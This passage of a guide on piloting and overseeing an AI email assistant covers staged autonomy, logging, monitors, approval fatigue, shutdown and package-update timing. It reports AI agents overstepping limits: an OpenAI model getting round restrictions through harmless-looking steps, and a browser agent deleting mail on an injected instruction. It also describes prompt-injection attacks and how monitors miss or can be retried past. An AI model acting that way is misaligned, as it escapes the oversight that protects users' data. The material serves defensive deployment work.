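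The Five Eyes agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reported that the NCSC has also outlined a way to rate automated cyber defense actions by risk. The least risky actions often only advise a person. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that researchers still need ways to prove that an action which looks low-risk really is.

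The example firm could sort its assistant's possible actions like this:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the firm undo it? | Most freedom allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Very little, since only the user sees it | Yes | No approval |
| Move an email to a folder | The user misses a message for a while | Yes, if the log records the move | No approval |
| Send a colleague a reminder | Confusion, or a false request from a trusted name | Partly; the colleague may already have acted | No approval, with a fixed template |
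| Share a file inside the firm | The wrong colleague reads private details | Partly; ending access does not erase what the colleague read | Approval each time |
| Delete an email | The firm loses a record | Yes, until the recovery period ends | Approval each time |
| Edit a customer's record | A wrong bill or delivery | Usually, if nobody has used the new details | Approval each time |
| Send a message outside the firm | Confidential data leaves | No | Blocked |

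The reminder template reduces what an attacker could achieve, because the assistant can fill in only a colleague's name, a task from the firm's task list, and a date. Hidden instructions in an email might still trigger an unnecessary reminder, but they could not make the assistant write a convincing request for a password.

An administrator should try to undo each type of action on a test account before the firm stops requiring approval for it. If moving one email back takes a minute, repairing 10,000 misfiled emails would take about 167 hours. A cap on the tool's actions per hour keeps reversible mistakes from becoming too numerous to undo.

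### A ladder of six steps

The ladder below applies the agencies' general advice to decisions at the example firm. The number of tasks at each step is a starting point, to be adjusted for how much harm a mistake would do. A serious error is one that harms someone, exposes private data or involves a forbidden action.

| Step | Entry conditions | Evidence to collect | Who decides to enter | What sends the tool back |
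|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | A written task, a worst outcome and false data | Attack results, working blocks and complete logs | Head of security | A block fails, or an action is missing from the logs |
| Shadow mode | The tool has passed its admission test; the firm has blocked every outgoing route | Proposed actions compared with what staff did | Head of the department that owns the data | Data leaves, or a connector gains a permission |
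| Read-only | 300 reviewed proposals with no serious error | False summaries, unexpected access to files and results of planted attacks | Head of department, with security advice | A user sees a file they should not, or an attack changes an answer |
| Actions with approval | Four weeks without a serious error; staff can undo each action | Rejected proposals, reasons for rejection and time needed to undo errors | Head of department, with security advice | An action happens without approval or differs from what the user approved |
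| Limited independent actions | 3,000 approved actions of the same type with no serious error | Checked samples, complaints and errors for each type of action | The person who answers for the worst outcome | One serious error, or a model change before retesting |
| Wider use | Good results in each group that already has the tool; enough staff to monitor more | The same measures for each department, plus outside reports | Senior management, with the tool's owner | A new weakness that current controls do not contain |

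The isolated copy used for the admission test provides the evidence for the first step. In shadow mode, the assistant works on real emails and files, but the software records its proposed actions instead of carrying them out. The firm might do this with 30 mailboxes for four weeks. Reviewers then compare each proposal with what the employee did and, when the two differ, decide which was right.

Shadow mode still exposes real data. The ShadowLeak attack needed only an agent that could read mail and contact a website, so the firm has to block outgoing routes before it connects the first mailbox. Shadow mode is also a weak test of longer tasks. If the assistant proposes asking a colleague for a document, nobody sends the message, so the reviewers never learn what the assistant would have done with the reply.

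At the read-only step, staff see the assistant's answers and begin to rely on them. The main new danger is that a false or incomplete answer leads someone to make a poor decision. Users may also discover that they can open files they never knew existed, and the firm should correct those permissions before adding more people.

When the assistant starts to act with users' approval, the software should show them the exact recipient, content and effect of each action. A prompt such as "Send reminder?" is too vague to approve. The share of actions that users reject is useful evidence, but a low share may mean only that busy users have stopped reading the prompts, so the approval process also needs monitoring.

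The firm should then grant independence separately for each type of action, because a good record with reminders doesn't show that the assistant can safely delete email. The firm could let it send reminders without approval on weekdays from nine to five, extend that to evenings after a month, and still require approval for everything else. A department that joins later should start at the read-only step because its work and outside contacts are different.

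After a failure, the tool should return to the highest step at which the same failure would have done no harm. If the assistant sends a reminder to the wrong person, the firm can require approval for reminders again. If it unexpectedly contacts an outside server, the firm should disconnect it from all real data. Any administrator on duty should be able to narrow access immediately, but only the person named in the table should be able to widen it again.

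Each step also needs a review date. Without one, a trial can become permanent because nobody ended it, or a useful tool can stay limited to 50 people for a year while the other 950 go without it. Some uses should stay on a lower step permanently. The firm decided that an employee must check and send every reply to a customer, and a good record does not by itself change how much damage a false promise would do.

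### What a run of clean tasks proves

The thresholds of 300 and 3,000 come from applying the formula for repeated attacks to ordinary mistakes. If the assistant fails at a fraction *p* of similar, independent tasks, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

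Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were 1%, the firm would still see a clean run this long about one time in 20.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often the assistant acts. If each employee's assistant sends four reminders a week, the whole firm will send 4,000:

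| Reminders with no failure | 95% upper bound | Faulty reminders a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |

With 250 users, the firm would collect 3,000 reminders in three weeks but would need 30 weeks to collect 30,000. The firm can probably live with four misdirected reminders a week, but four leaked contracts a week would be intolerable. A longer pilot is not a practical way to rule out rare but very harmful failures, so the firm blocks outside messages instead of waiting for a good record.

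The bound also depends on how the firm counts. Ten nearly identical reminders from one employee provide less evidence than ten from different people. Reviewers have to check every task, since an unnoticed failure would be counted as a success. If one failure occurs in 300 tasks, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. A firm that restarts the count after every failure and reports only its first clean run would be hiding the earlier failures. It can start a new count after actually fixing the problem, but it should keep the old count in the record.

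The calculation gives no bound on attacks because it assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, and attackers deliberately create tasks that differ from them.

### How much exposure a pilot saves

Starting small also limits how many people an undiscovered flaw can affect. Suppose the assistant has a flaw from the first day, somebody discovers it after six weeks, and the firm switches the assistant off. The exposure, in user-weeks, is the number of users multiplied by the number of weeks. The firm could give everyone access at once, or give it to 5% of staff for four weeks and then to 25%.

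| Plan | First four weeks | Next two weeks | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 6,000 user-weeks |
| 5%, then 25% | 50 × 4 = 200 | 250 × 2 = 500 | 700 user-weeks |

The staged plan cuts exposure by 88% and limits an attack in the sixth week to 250 mailboxes instead of 1,000.

User-weeks are only a rough measure of harm. One week of access to the finance director's mailbox could do more damage than a year of access to a trainee's. The firm can reduce harm further by adding the most sensitive mailboxes last, but it then won't learn how the assistant handles them until late in the rollout.

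### When a pilot misses the flaw

The exposure calculation assumes that discovery takes six weeks under either plan. That is reasonable if an outside researcher finds the flaw, because the researcher's progress does not depend on how many people at the firm use the assistant. It is less reasonable if the firm's own users have to notice something wrong.

Suppose each user-week has a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing the flaw. On average, the firm will then accumulate 2,000 user-weeks before anyone notices, whichever plan it chose. That takes two weeks if everyone is connected, and about 11 if the firm connects 50 users for four weeks and 250 afterwards. The pilot delays discovery but doesn't reduce the average exposure before it. The firm still gains something, because a single attack reaches fewer mailboxes and there are fewer users to disconnect, but much less than 88%.

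A delay in finding the flaw can be worse if the firm keeps expanding access. Suppose it gives the assistant to all 1,000 staff after eight weeks because nothing has gone wrong. By then, the staged plan has accumulated 1,200 user-weeks, and each further week adds 1,000. If nobody finds the flaw until nearly the end of week 13, total exposure reaches 6,000 user-weeks, the same as if everyone had started at once and somebody had found the flaw after six weeks.

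Attackers may also ignore a small pilot. A criminal who wants the firm's contracts has little reason to target an assistant that reaches only 50 mailboxes, and may not know that it exists. Even a criminal who sends the same malicious email to ten random employees has only about a 40% chance of reaching any of those 50 mailboxes. A month without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the assistant could resist one.

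People who volunteer for a pilot are often confident with technology and quick to spot a strange answer, but they may also be more adventurous and connect tools that other staff would leave alone. If most of them work in IT, the pilot will not show what happens when a receptionist opens 80 emails a day from strangers.

A pilot is still worth running despite these problems, but the firm has to look for flaws instead of waiting for them to appear. It should choose some participants by role, including a few who would not have volunteered, and it should run its own attacks on the pilot. With the vendor's permission, testers could send 60 varied injections a week to the pilot mailboxes, each asking for something harmless that the firm can detect. Over four weeks, that would be 240 attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, the team would have about a 91% chance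 of seeing at least one succeed. Participants should know that tests will take place, but not which emails are tests.

Outside reports cover part of what the firm cannot test. Other customers and researchers look for flaws in a popular assistant, and a four-week step gives the firm time to receive their findings. Waiting helps less with a connector that hardly anybody else uses, so the firm should test it more itself or keep the number of users small for longer. Before widening access, the firm should check the log of reports and postpone the decision if a relevant report is still open.

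### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic introduced its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan (*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, August 2025). Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking.

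New safeguards reduced the overall attack success rate to 11.2%. They reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four attack types designed for browsers, such as instructions in form fields that a person cannot see. A success rate of 11.2% is still high for a tool that can act in a user's accounts. Anthropic also blocked some categories of website, including financial services, and made the agent ask before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

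In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time with improved safeguards and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The test differed from August's, so the result does not show an elevenfold improvement. By July 2026, no attack succeeded in browser tests of the later Opus 5.

The figures come from Anthropic's own tests and do not cover what happened to the 1,000 pilot users. It is therefore unclear how much the company learnt from the pilot and how much from its own attacks on the product, which did not require a release.

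The tests also focused on prompt injection, so customers could not have used the falling injection rates to predict the coding flaw that Manifold Security reported nine months after the pilot began. A firm that gave the extension to more staff but kept approval switched on would have faced the less severe form of that flaw.

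## Monitoring the tool and pulling it back

The example firm's plan for widening access depends on someone noticing when the assistant does something wrong. The firm therefore needs a record of the assistant's actions and a way to find the few harmful ones among thousands of ordinary ones. It must also be able to switch the assistant off quickly and know what to do next.

### What to log and where

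Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise her unread mail, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction. The assistant follows it, searching the file store for contracts and copying their terms into a calendar event that outsiders can read. It then gives her an accurate summary. Anyone who checked only her request and the summary would find nothing wrong. The same check would have missed the false note in the MemGhost attack.

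The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies therefore advise organisations to monitor everything an agent does, not just the text that goes in and comes out. The example firm needs six kinds of record:

| Record | What to store | What it helps the firm find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The user, the time and the exact request | Whether anyone asked for the action |
| Material retrieved | Every email, file and web page the assistant read | Where a hidden instruction came from |
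| Tool calls | The tool, with details such as the recipient or search terms | What the assistant tried to do, including failed attempts |
| Permission changes | The old and new access, and who changed it | Whether the assistant could do more than the firm had approved |
| Approvals | What the screen showed, who decided and how quickly | Whether that person could have spotted the problem |
| Results | What changed, with a copy of the earlier version | How to undo it |

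CIR Magazine reported that the UK's NCSC wants each action to be traceable to a particular system or user. If the assistant works under an employee's account, nobody can tell from the log which actions were hers and which were the assistant's, which is another reason to give the assistant a separate identity.

The agent must not be able to alter the log. In one of the agencies' invented cases, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. The NCSC's August advice also calls for tamper-proof logs, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. The example firm can copy its logs every few minutes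 to separate storage that the assistant's account cannot reach.

The vendor of a hosted assistant produces most of these records, so the firm should check them against its own. If the firm's mail system shows a message from the assistant that is missing from the vendor's log, the log is incomplete. This comparison would not have revealed ShadowLeak, because the data left directly from OpenAI's servers. To cover that route, the vendor's log has to include the web requests its servers make for the customer.

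Agents' logs are large and repetitive, so the firm can save space by storing a reference to each of its own files instead of a copy. It should still copy text from outside, because an attacker may later change or delete the original. Keeping the logs for twelve months is reasonable. Customers learnt of ShadowLeak seven months after Deep Research launched, and would have needed logs going back that far to check the whole period. The logs will contain confidential mail, so only a few people should be able to read them.

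### Rules, baselines and model-based monitors

A rule flags or blocks any action that meets a fixed condition, such as more than 20 reminders in an hour or an attempt to open the payroll folder. Rules need few resources, and an administrator can test one in minutes, but they catch only actions that somebody anticipated. For example, an agent that copied a contract into internal notes one paragraph at a time might stay within every limit.

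A behavioural baseline is a description of normal activity that monitoring software builds from past records. If an accountant's assistant usually opens 40 files a day, opening 900 at 3 a.m. raises an alert even without a specific rule against it. However, a thief who opens only the one contract he wants may not raise one. Baselines also cause false alarms when work changes, for example at the end of the financial year, and software that learns its baseline during an attack may treat the attack as normal. The agencies warn that an attacker using a trusted agent's identity may also go unnoticed because the activity looks normal.

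Decoys can produce alerts with few false alarms. In November 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to place decoys where no legitimate user would go, as an early warning of attacks by criminals' own AI agents (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*). The example firm could put a decoy file in its file store, but the assistant might find it during a legitimate search. The alert should therefore trigger only when a unique phrase from the file appears in a message or calendar entry.

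A model-based monitor uses a second language model to judge what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, a programming agent. By default, Claude Code asked the user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, the monitor makes most of those decisions. It sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them.

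The monitor works in two steps. A fast check gives a yes-or-no result and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model reviews it again at greater length. On 10,000 real actions by agents used by Anthropic staff, the fast check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together flagged 0.4%.

The second step also let more dangerous actions through. The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the fast check alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the monitor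 did not check some file edits.

The example firm can set rules in its own mail and sign-in systems, but a model-based monitor that can block a hosted assistant's actions usually has to come from the vendor. The firm should ask the vendor for both the monitor's false-alarm rate and the rate at which it misses harmful actions, because a monitor that rarely raises false alarms can still let many harmful actions through.

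### Five harmful actions among 50,000

Once all 1,000 staff have the assistant, it might take 50,000 actions a day, or 50 for each employee. Suppose that five of those are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the firm would get:

True alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alerts = 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be genuine. This is the base-rate problem, in which even a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more false alerts than true ones because harmful actions are rare. At five minutes each, a day's alerts would take 42 hours to review, and reviewers who find that nearly every alert is false may start to dismiss the genuine ones.

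Five harmful actions a day is a pessimistic assumption, but if there were fewer, a larger share of the alerts would be false. With five a month, the firm would get four or five true alerts and about 11,000 false ones over 22 working days.

The firm gains much more by having the monitor check fewer actions than by improving its catch rate, since a monitor that caught every harmful action would add only half a true alert a day. Suppose 48,000 of the 50,000 actions are searches, reading and saving drafts. These can do little damage by themselves while the firm blocks every route out, so the firm logs them but does not send them to the monitor. The other 2,000 actions share, delete, change or send something, and include four of the five harmful actions.

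| What the monitor checks | Error rates | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 actions | Misses 10%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| All 50,000 actions | Misses 17%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 4.2 | 200 | 2% |
| The 2,000 with more impact | Misses 10%, wrongly flags 1% | 3.6 | 20 | 15% |
| The 2,000 with more impact | Misses 17%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 3.3 | 8 | 29% |

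The second and fourth rows use rates that Anthropic measured in programming work. The rates for an email assistant could be quite different.

In the third row, reviewing the alerts takes about two hours a day instead of 42. But the monitor does not check the fifth harmful action, so the average number missed rises from 0.5 to 1.4 a day. This increase is acceptable only if the unmonitored actions cannot do serious harm. The firm should retest its blocks regularly and read a random sample of the logged searches every week.

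Reviewers should start with alerts that could involve the most harm. An attempt to send a file outside the firm should be reviewed before a reminder sent to the wrong colleague, even if the mail system stopped the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend prioritizing cases in which a safeguard blocked the agent or a person refused a request. The software should also combine alerts from the same task, so that ten suspicious deletions become one case. If a harmless weekly report raises an alert every Monday, an administrator can correct the rule once.

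Some alerts can be handled without a person. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so after a false alarm it usually needs only one more attempt. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying until it found a version of the action that the monitor allowed.

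### How carefully people approve requests

Human approval protects the firm only if the person reads the request, and approval rates alone don't show whether people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all of them were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, perhaps because they read plans more closely, or only because plans need changing more often.

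Anthropic also tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research company. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the auto mode monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They added little protection beyond the monitor, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed.

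These testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for the example firm's staff. The decline over a session is more informative, although testers with nothing at stake may get bored sooner than employees.

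Habits also change over months. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they had stopped checking every step and stepped in when something went wrong. This is plausible, but the study measured settings and interruptions, not what people noticed. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom the tool has worked well.

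In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change among programmers who review code that AI agents submit to public software projects. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

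The submissions had not become shorter. The reviewers had not become more lenient about everything either, since approval of code written by human programmers in the same projects fell. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues thought declining scrutiny explained this best, but better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no measure of code quality. The median time for a review to arrive also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attributed mainly to submissions waiting in a queue.

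The evidence is strong enough for the example firm to ask for approval sparingly. If every action needed approval, each employee would face about 50 requests a day. After that many requests, Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in 20. Reminders need no approval under the firm's permissions. If they make up 800 of the 2,000 higher-impact actions, the remaining 1,200 would mean about one request per employee per day.

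The firm can also measure how carefully staff review requests. After telling staff that it will run tests, it can send 100 of them one obviously wrong request each, such as a request to share a salary file with the whole company, and ensure that approving it does nothing. If 60 people approve, the firm can't rely on approval for that action and should restrict it in software. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

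### Withdrawing the assistant

Every organisation that uses autonomous agents should be able to "pull the plug" quickly, in the words of the NCSC's August advice. If the example firm's assistant takes 50,000 actions in an eight-hour day, it takes about 100 a minute, so a shutdown that lasts ten minutes allows about 1,000 more. A compensating control, such as switching off one connector, will be enough for many problems. For a serious incident, the administrator on duty should withdraw the assistant in this order:

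1. Stop the agent. This includes scheduled tasks and any other agents it has started. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the model. Only the vendor can do that for a hosted assistant, so the firm needs an emergency contact there, and in the meantime goes straight to the second step.
2. Revoke its credentials. The NCSC lists the kinds to look for, including API keys (passwords that programs use), OAuth grants (permissions to act in a user's account), SSH keys (which open remote connections to servers) and sessions that are still signed in. The administrator then tries to read a test mailbox through the assistant, because some credentials keep working for a while after someone cancels them.
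3. Keep the logs. Suspend automatic deletion, export the vendor's records, and copy the assistant's memory and settings before anyone resets them. Deleting the whole workspace would feel safe but could destroy the evidence.
4. Reverse what the firm can reverse. The log of results shows what each file or customer record contained before. The firm should also remove any notes an attacker has planted in the assistant's memory, or the attack may resume when the assistant returns.
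5. Inform those affected. Colleagues need to know which messages to ignore, and customers need to know what data left the firm. UK and EU data protection law gives the firm 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
6. Decide on return. The person who answers for the worst outcome decides, once the firm knows the cause or has blocked every route the attacker could use.

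Rollback means returning the tool to an earlier version, narrower access or a lower level of autonomy. The agencies recommend that developers make it possible to return to an earlier version. Customers of a hosted assistant may not be able to choose its version, in which case they can reduce only its access and autonomy.

The incident may also start at a supplier. In August 2026 Beacon CRM, whose customer-records software more than 1,000 charities use, told its customers and the UK's data protection regulator that somebody had used compromised credentials to enter its systems. The attacker had probably copied all its customers' data, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*. A firm whose assistant connects to a breached supplier should revoke that connector's credentials, even if the assistant itself is working normally.

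### Triggers and rehearsals

The firm should decide in advance what will make it withdraw the assistant. During an incident, the people who depend on the tool will have good reasons to wait another hour. The agencies recommend having software restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. These triggers would suit the example firm, with Anthropic's limits as the starting point for the first:

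| Trigger | Automatic response | What the duty administrator does |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session | Stop the session | Reads the log the same day |
| An attempt to send data outside the firm | Pause that user's assistant | Looks for the source within an hour |
| No new logs for 15 minutes during working hours | Suspend the assistant for everyone | Restores logging and investigates the gap |
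| A decoy's phrase in a message or calendar entry | Suspend the assistant for everyone | Starts the full withdrawal |
| A forbidden action that succeeds, or a confirmed leak | Suspend the assistant for everyone | Starts the full withdrawal |

The duty administrator should be free to stop the assistant even when no trigger applies. A New Business article on the NCSC's May guidance advises that the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". At the example firm, this means nobody criticises an administrator for a shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary.

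A rehearsal shows whether the plan works. Once a quarter, a tester could make the assistant in the isolated copy send a false file to an outside account that the firm owns. The team then carries out all six steps while somebody records the times. The firm should learn how long it took to notice the leak, whether the old credentials still worked, and whether the team could identify every file involved from the logs. At least one rehearsal a year should be held in the evening with the deputy in charge, because the usual administrator may know steps that nobody wrote down.

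The firm should also warn staff and then switch off the real assistant for an hour. If a department can't do its work without the assistant, the firm would be under pressure to keep it running during an attack. That department needs a written procedure for doing the work manually before it gets wider access.

### OpenAI's pause and return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got round technical restrictions to finish its tasks, in ways that the company's earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI noticed this by monitoring the model, paused access, and then restored it in 2026.

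OpenAI's existing controls checked one action at a time, and the model could reach a harmful result through steps that each looked acceptable. So OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions.

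Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

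The order of events is a good one for other organisations to follow, but there is little evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI did not publish the number of incidents, catches or false alarms. The model does not always repeat its behaviour in a rerun, so a rerun without incidents may be due to chance rather than the safeguards. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. The example firm should grade a near miss like that by the harm it could have done.

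By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Those cases may involve other models and do not prove that the new monitor failed, but they show that one model's successful return to use is weak evidence about a company's other agents.

The example firm can use the same kind of rerun to test a new control. Suppose its assistant follows the instructions in a particular malicious email in one run out of five. After adding a control, the firm tries the email 14 more times and the attack never succeeds. If the control had made no difference, the chance of the attack failing 14 times in a row would be 0.8^14, or about 4%. The firm can be fairly confident that the control helps against that email, and should try reworded versions before it restores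 access.

### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

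An assistant that summarises mail and sends reminders would normally fall outside the high-risk category. If managers began using it to rank job applicants, the firm could come under the act without buying anything new. The inventory should therefore record what people use the assistant for as well as what it can do, and the firm should check this at each review.

The UK has no equivalent duty. The TechRadar article quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is likely to include rules on reporting AI incidents. The NCSC's August advice is not binding and was still interim in mid-November. But other laws already apply to what an assistant does, including the 72-hour rule for reporting personal data breaches. A firm without usable logs would struggle to tell the regulator whose data had leaked.

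## Timing updates to tools already in use

The example firm tested one version of its assistant, but the vendor and the connector suppliers will keep changing it. An update may fix a flaw that attackers know about, but it may also introduce a new flaw, change how the model behaves, or contain code that a criminal has inserted into a genuine product. The firm therefore takes a risk whether it installs an update at once or waits.

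Both risks appeared in one incident in October 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software send requests to models from many vendors. On 21 October, an attacker used its release system to publish a version that stole passwords and access keys. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the company suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability in its own copy of the program. If so, the vulnerability was still open in that copy when the attacker used it. Some users were then harmed because they installed the malicious version within two hours of its release.

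### Four kinds of change

The right delay depends on what has changed. These defaults would suit the example firm:

| Change | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix | A new version of Cursor stops hidden instructions from running code | Install the same day if outsiders can reach the hole, otherwise within a week |
| New feature or connector | A connector that could only read files can now edit them | Keep it off until the tool's owner approves it |
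| Change of model | The vendor replaces the model behind the assistant | Keep the old version while testing the new one, if the vendor allows it; require approval for actions again |
| Change in an outside component | A new release of an open-source package inside a program | Wait seven days, unless it fixes something urgent |

If a release contains both a security fix and a new feature, the firm should install it and switch the new feature off.

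### How a waiting period works

Most programs include packages, code that other people wrote and published. Python programmers usually download theirs from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. Neither registry reviews a package before publishing it, so a program set to use the newest version may get one published a minute ago.

With a waiting period, also called a cooldown, the installing software takes the newest version that has reached a set age. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, gives an invented example. A project uses a five-week-old version of LiteLLM, a safe version came out three weeks ago, and a malicious one came out yesterday. With a one-week wait, the project moves to the three-week-old version. Semgrep introduced this wait for its own programmers and let them make exceptions for known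 fixes and for packages it writes itself.

Waiting before installing updates has quickly become more common. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has by default waited three days after a release before proposing it, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Before that, programmers had to set a wait themselves. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had done so, most often choosing seven days. They did not measure whether the wait had prevented any attacks.

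A waiting period applies when software selects which version of a package to install. A lock file fixes the exact version of every package and includes a checksum that reveals any change to the package. Without a lock file, code can change after it has been reviewed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless add-on for an agent requested a package without specifying a version. An attacker could later publish a malicious version of that package, and the add-on would install it the next time it ran. A review at installation could not have found the malicious code because it did not yet exist.

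### How quickly tampered packages come to light

LiteLLM's October incident was its second of the year. The first, on 24 March 2026, is better documented. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used, and stolen the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The times below come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

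| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| First tampered version appears | 10:39 UTC |
| Second tampered version appears | 10:52 UTC |
| A user reports it to PyPI | 1 hour 19 minutes after upload |
| PyPI blocks further downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes after upload |
| LiteLLM and PyPI delete both versions | By 16:00 UTC |

Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted and how many downloads occurred. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, while Willison cites an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads over a longer period. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable because it runs the registry, but by any of these accounts, waiting one day before updating would have been enough to avoid the exposure.

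An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, found the malicious code partly by luck. A plugin in his copy of Cursor had installed LiteLLM as one of its components. A bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the computer. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Other cases in 2026 were shorter still. On 17 November, an attacker published a tampered version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. PyPI blocked it after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded another, which stayed up for about eight minutes. In October, researchers detected a tampered package from Tensorlake, a service for running agents, about 11 minutes after publication (Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows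 Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026)). AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five incidents from 2025 and 2026, all of which lasted less than a day.

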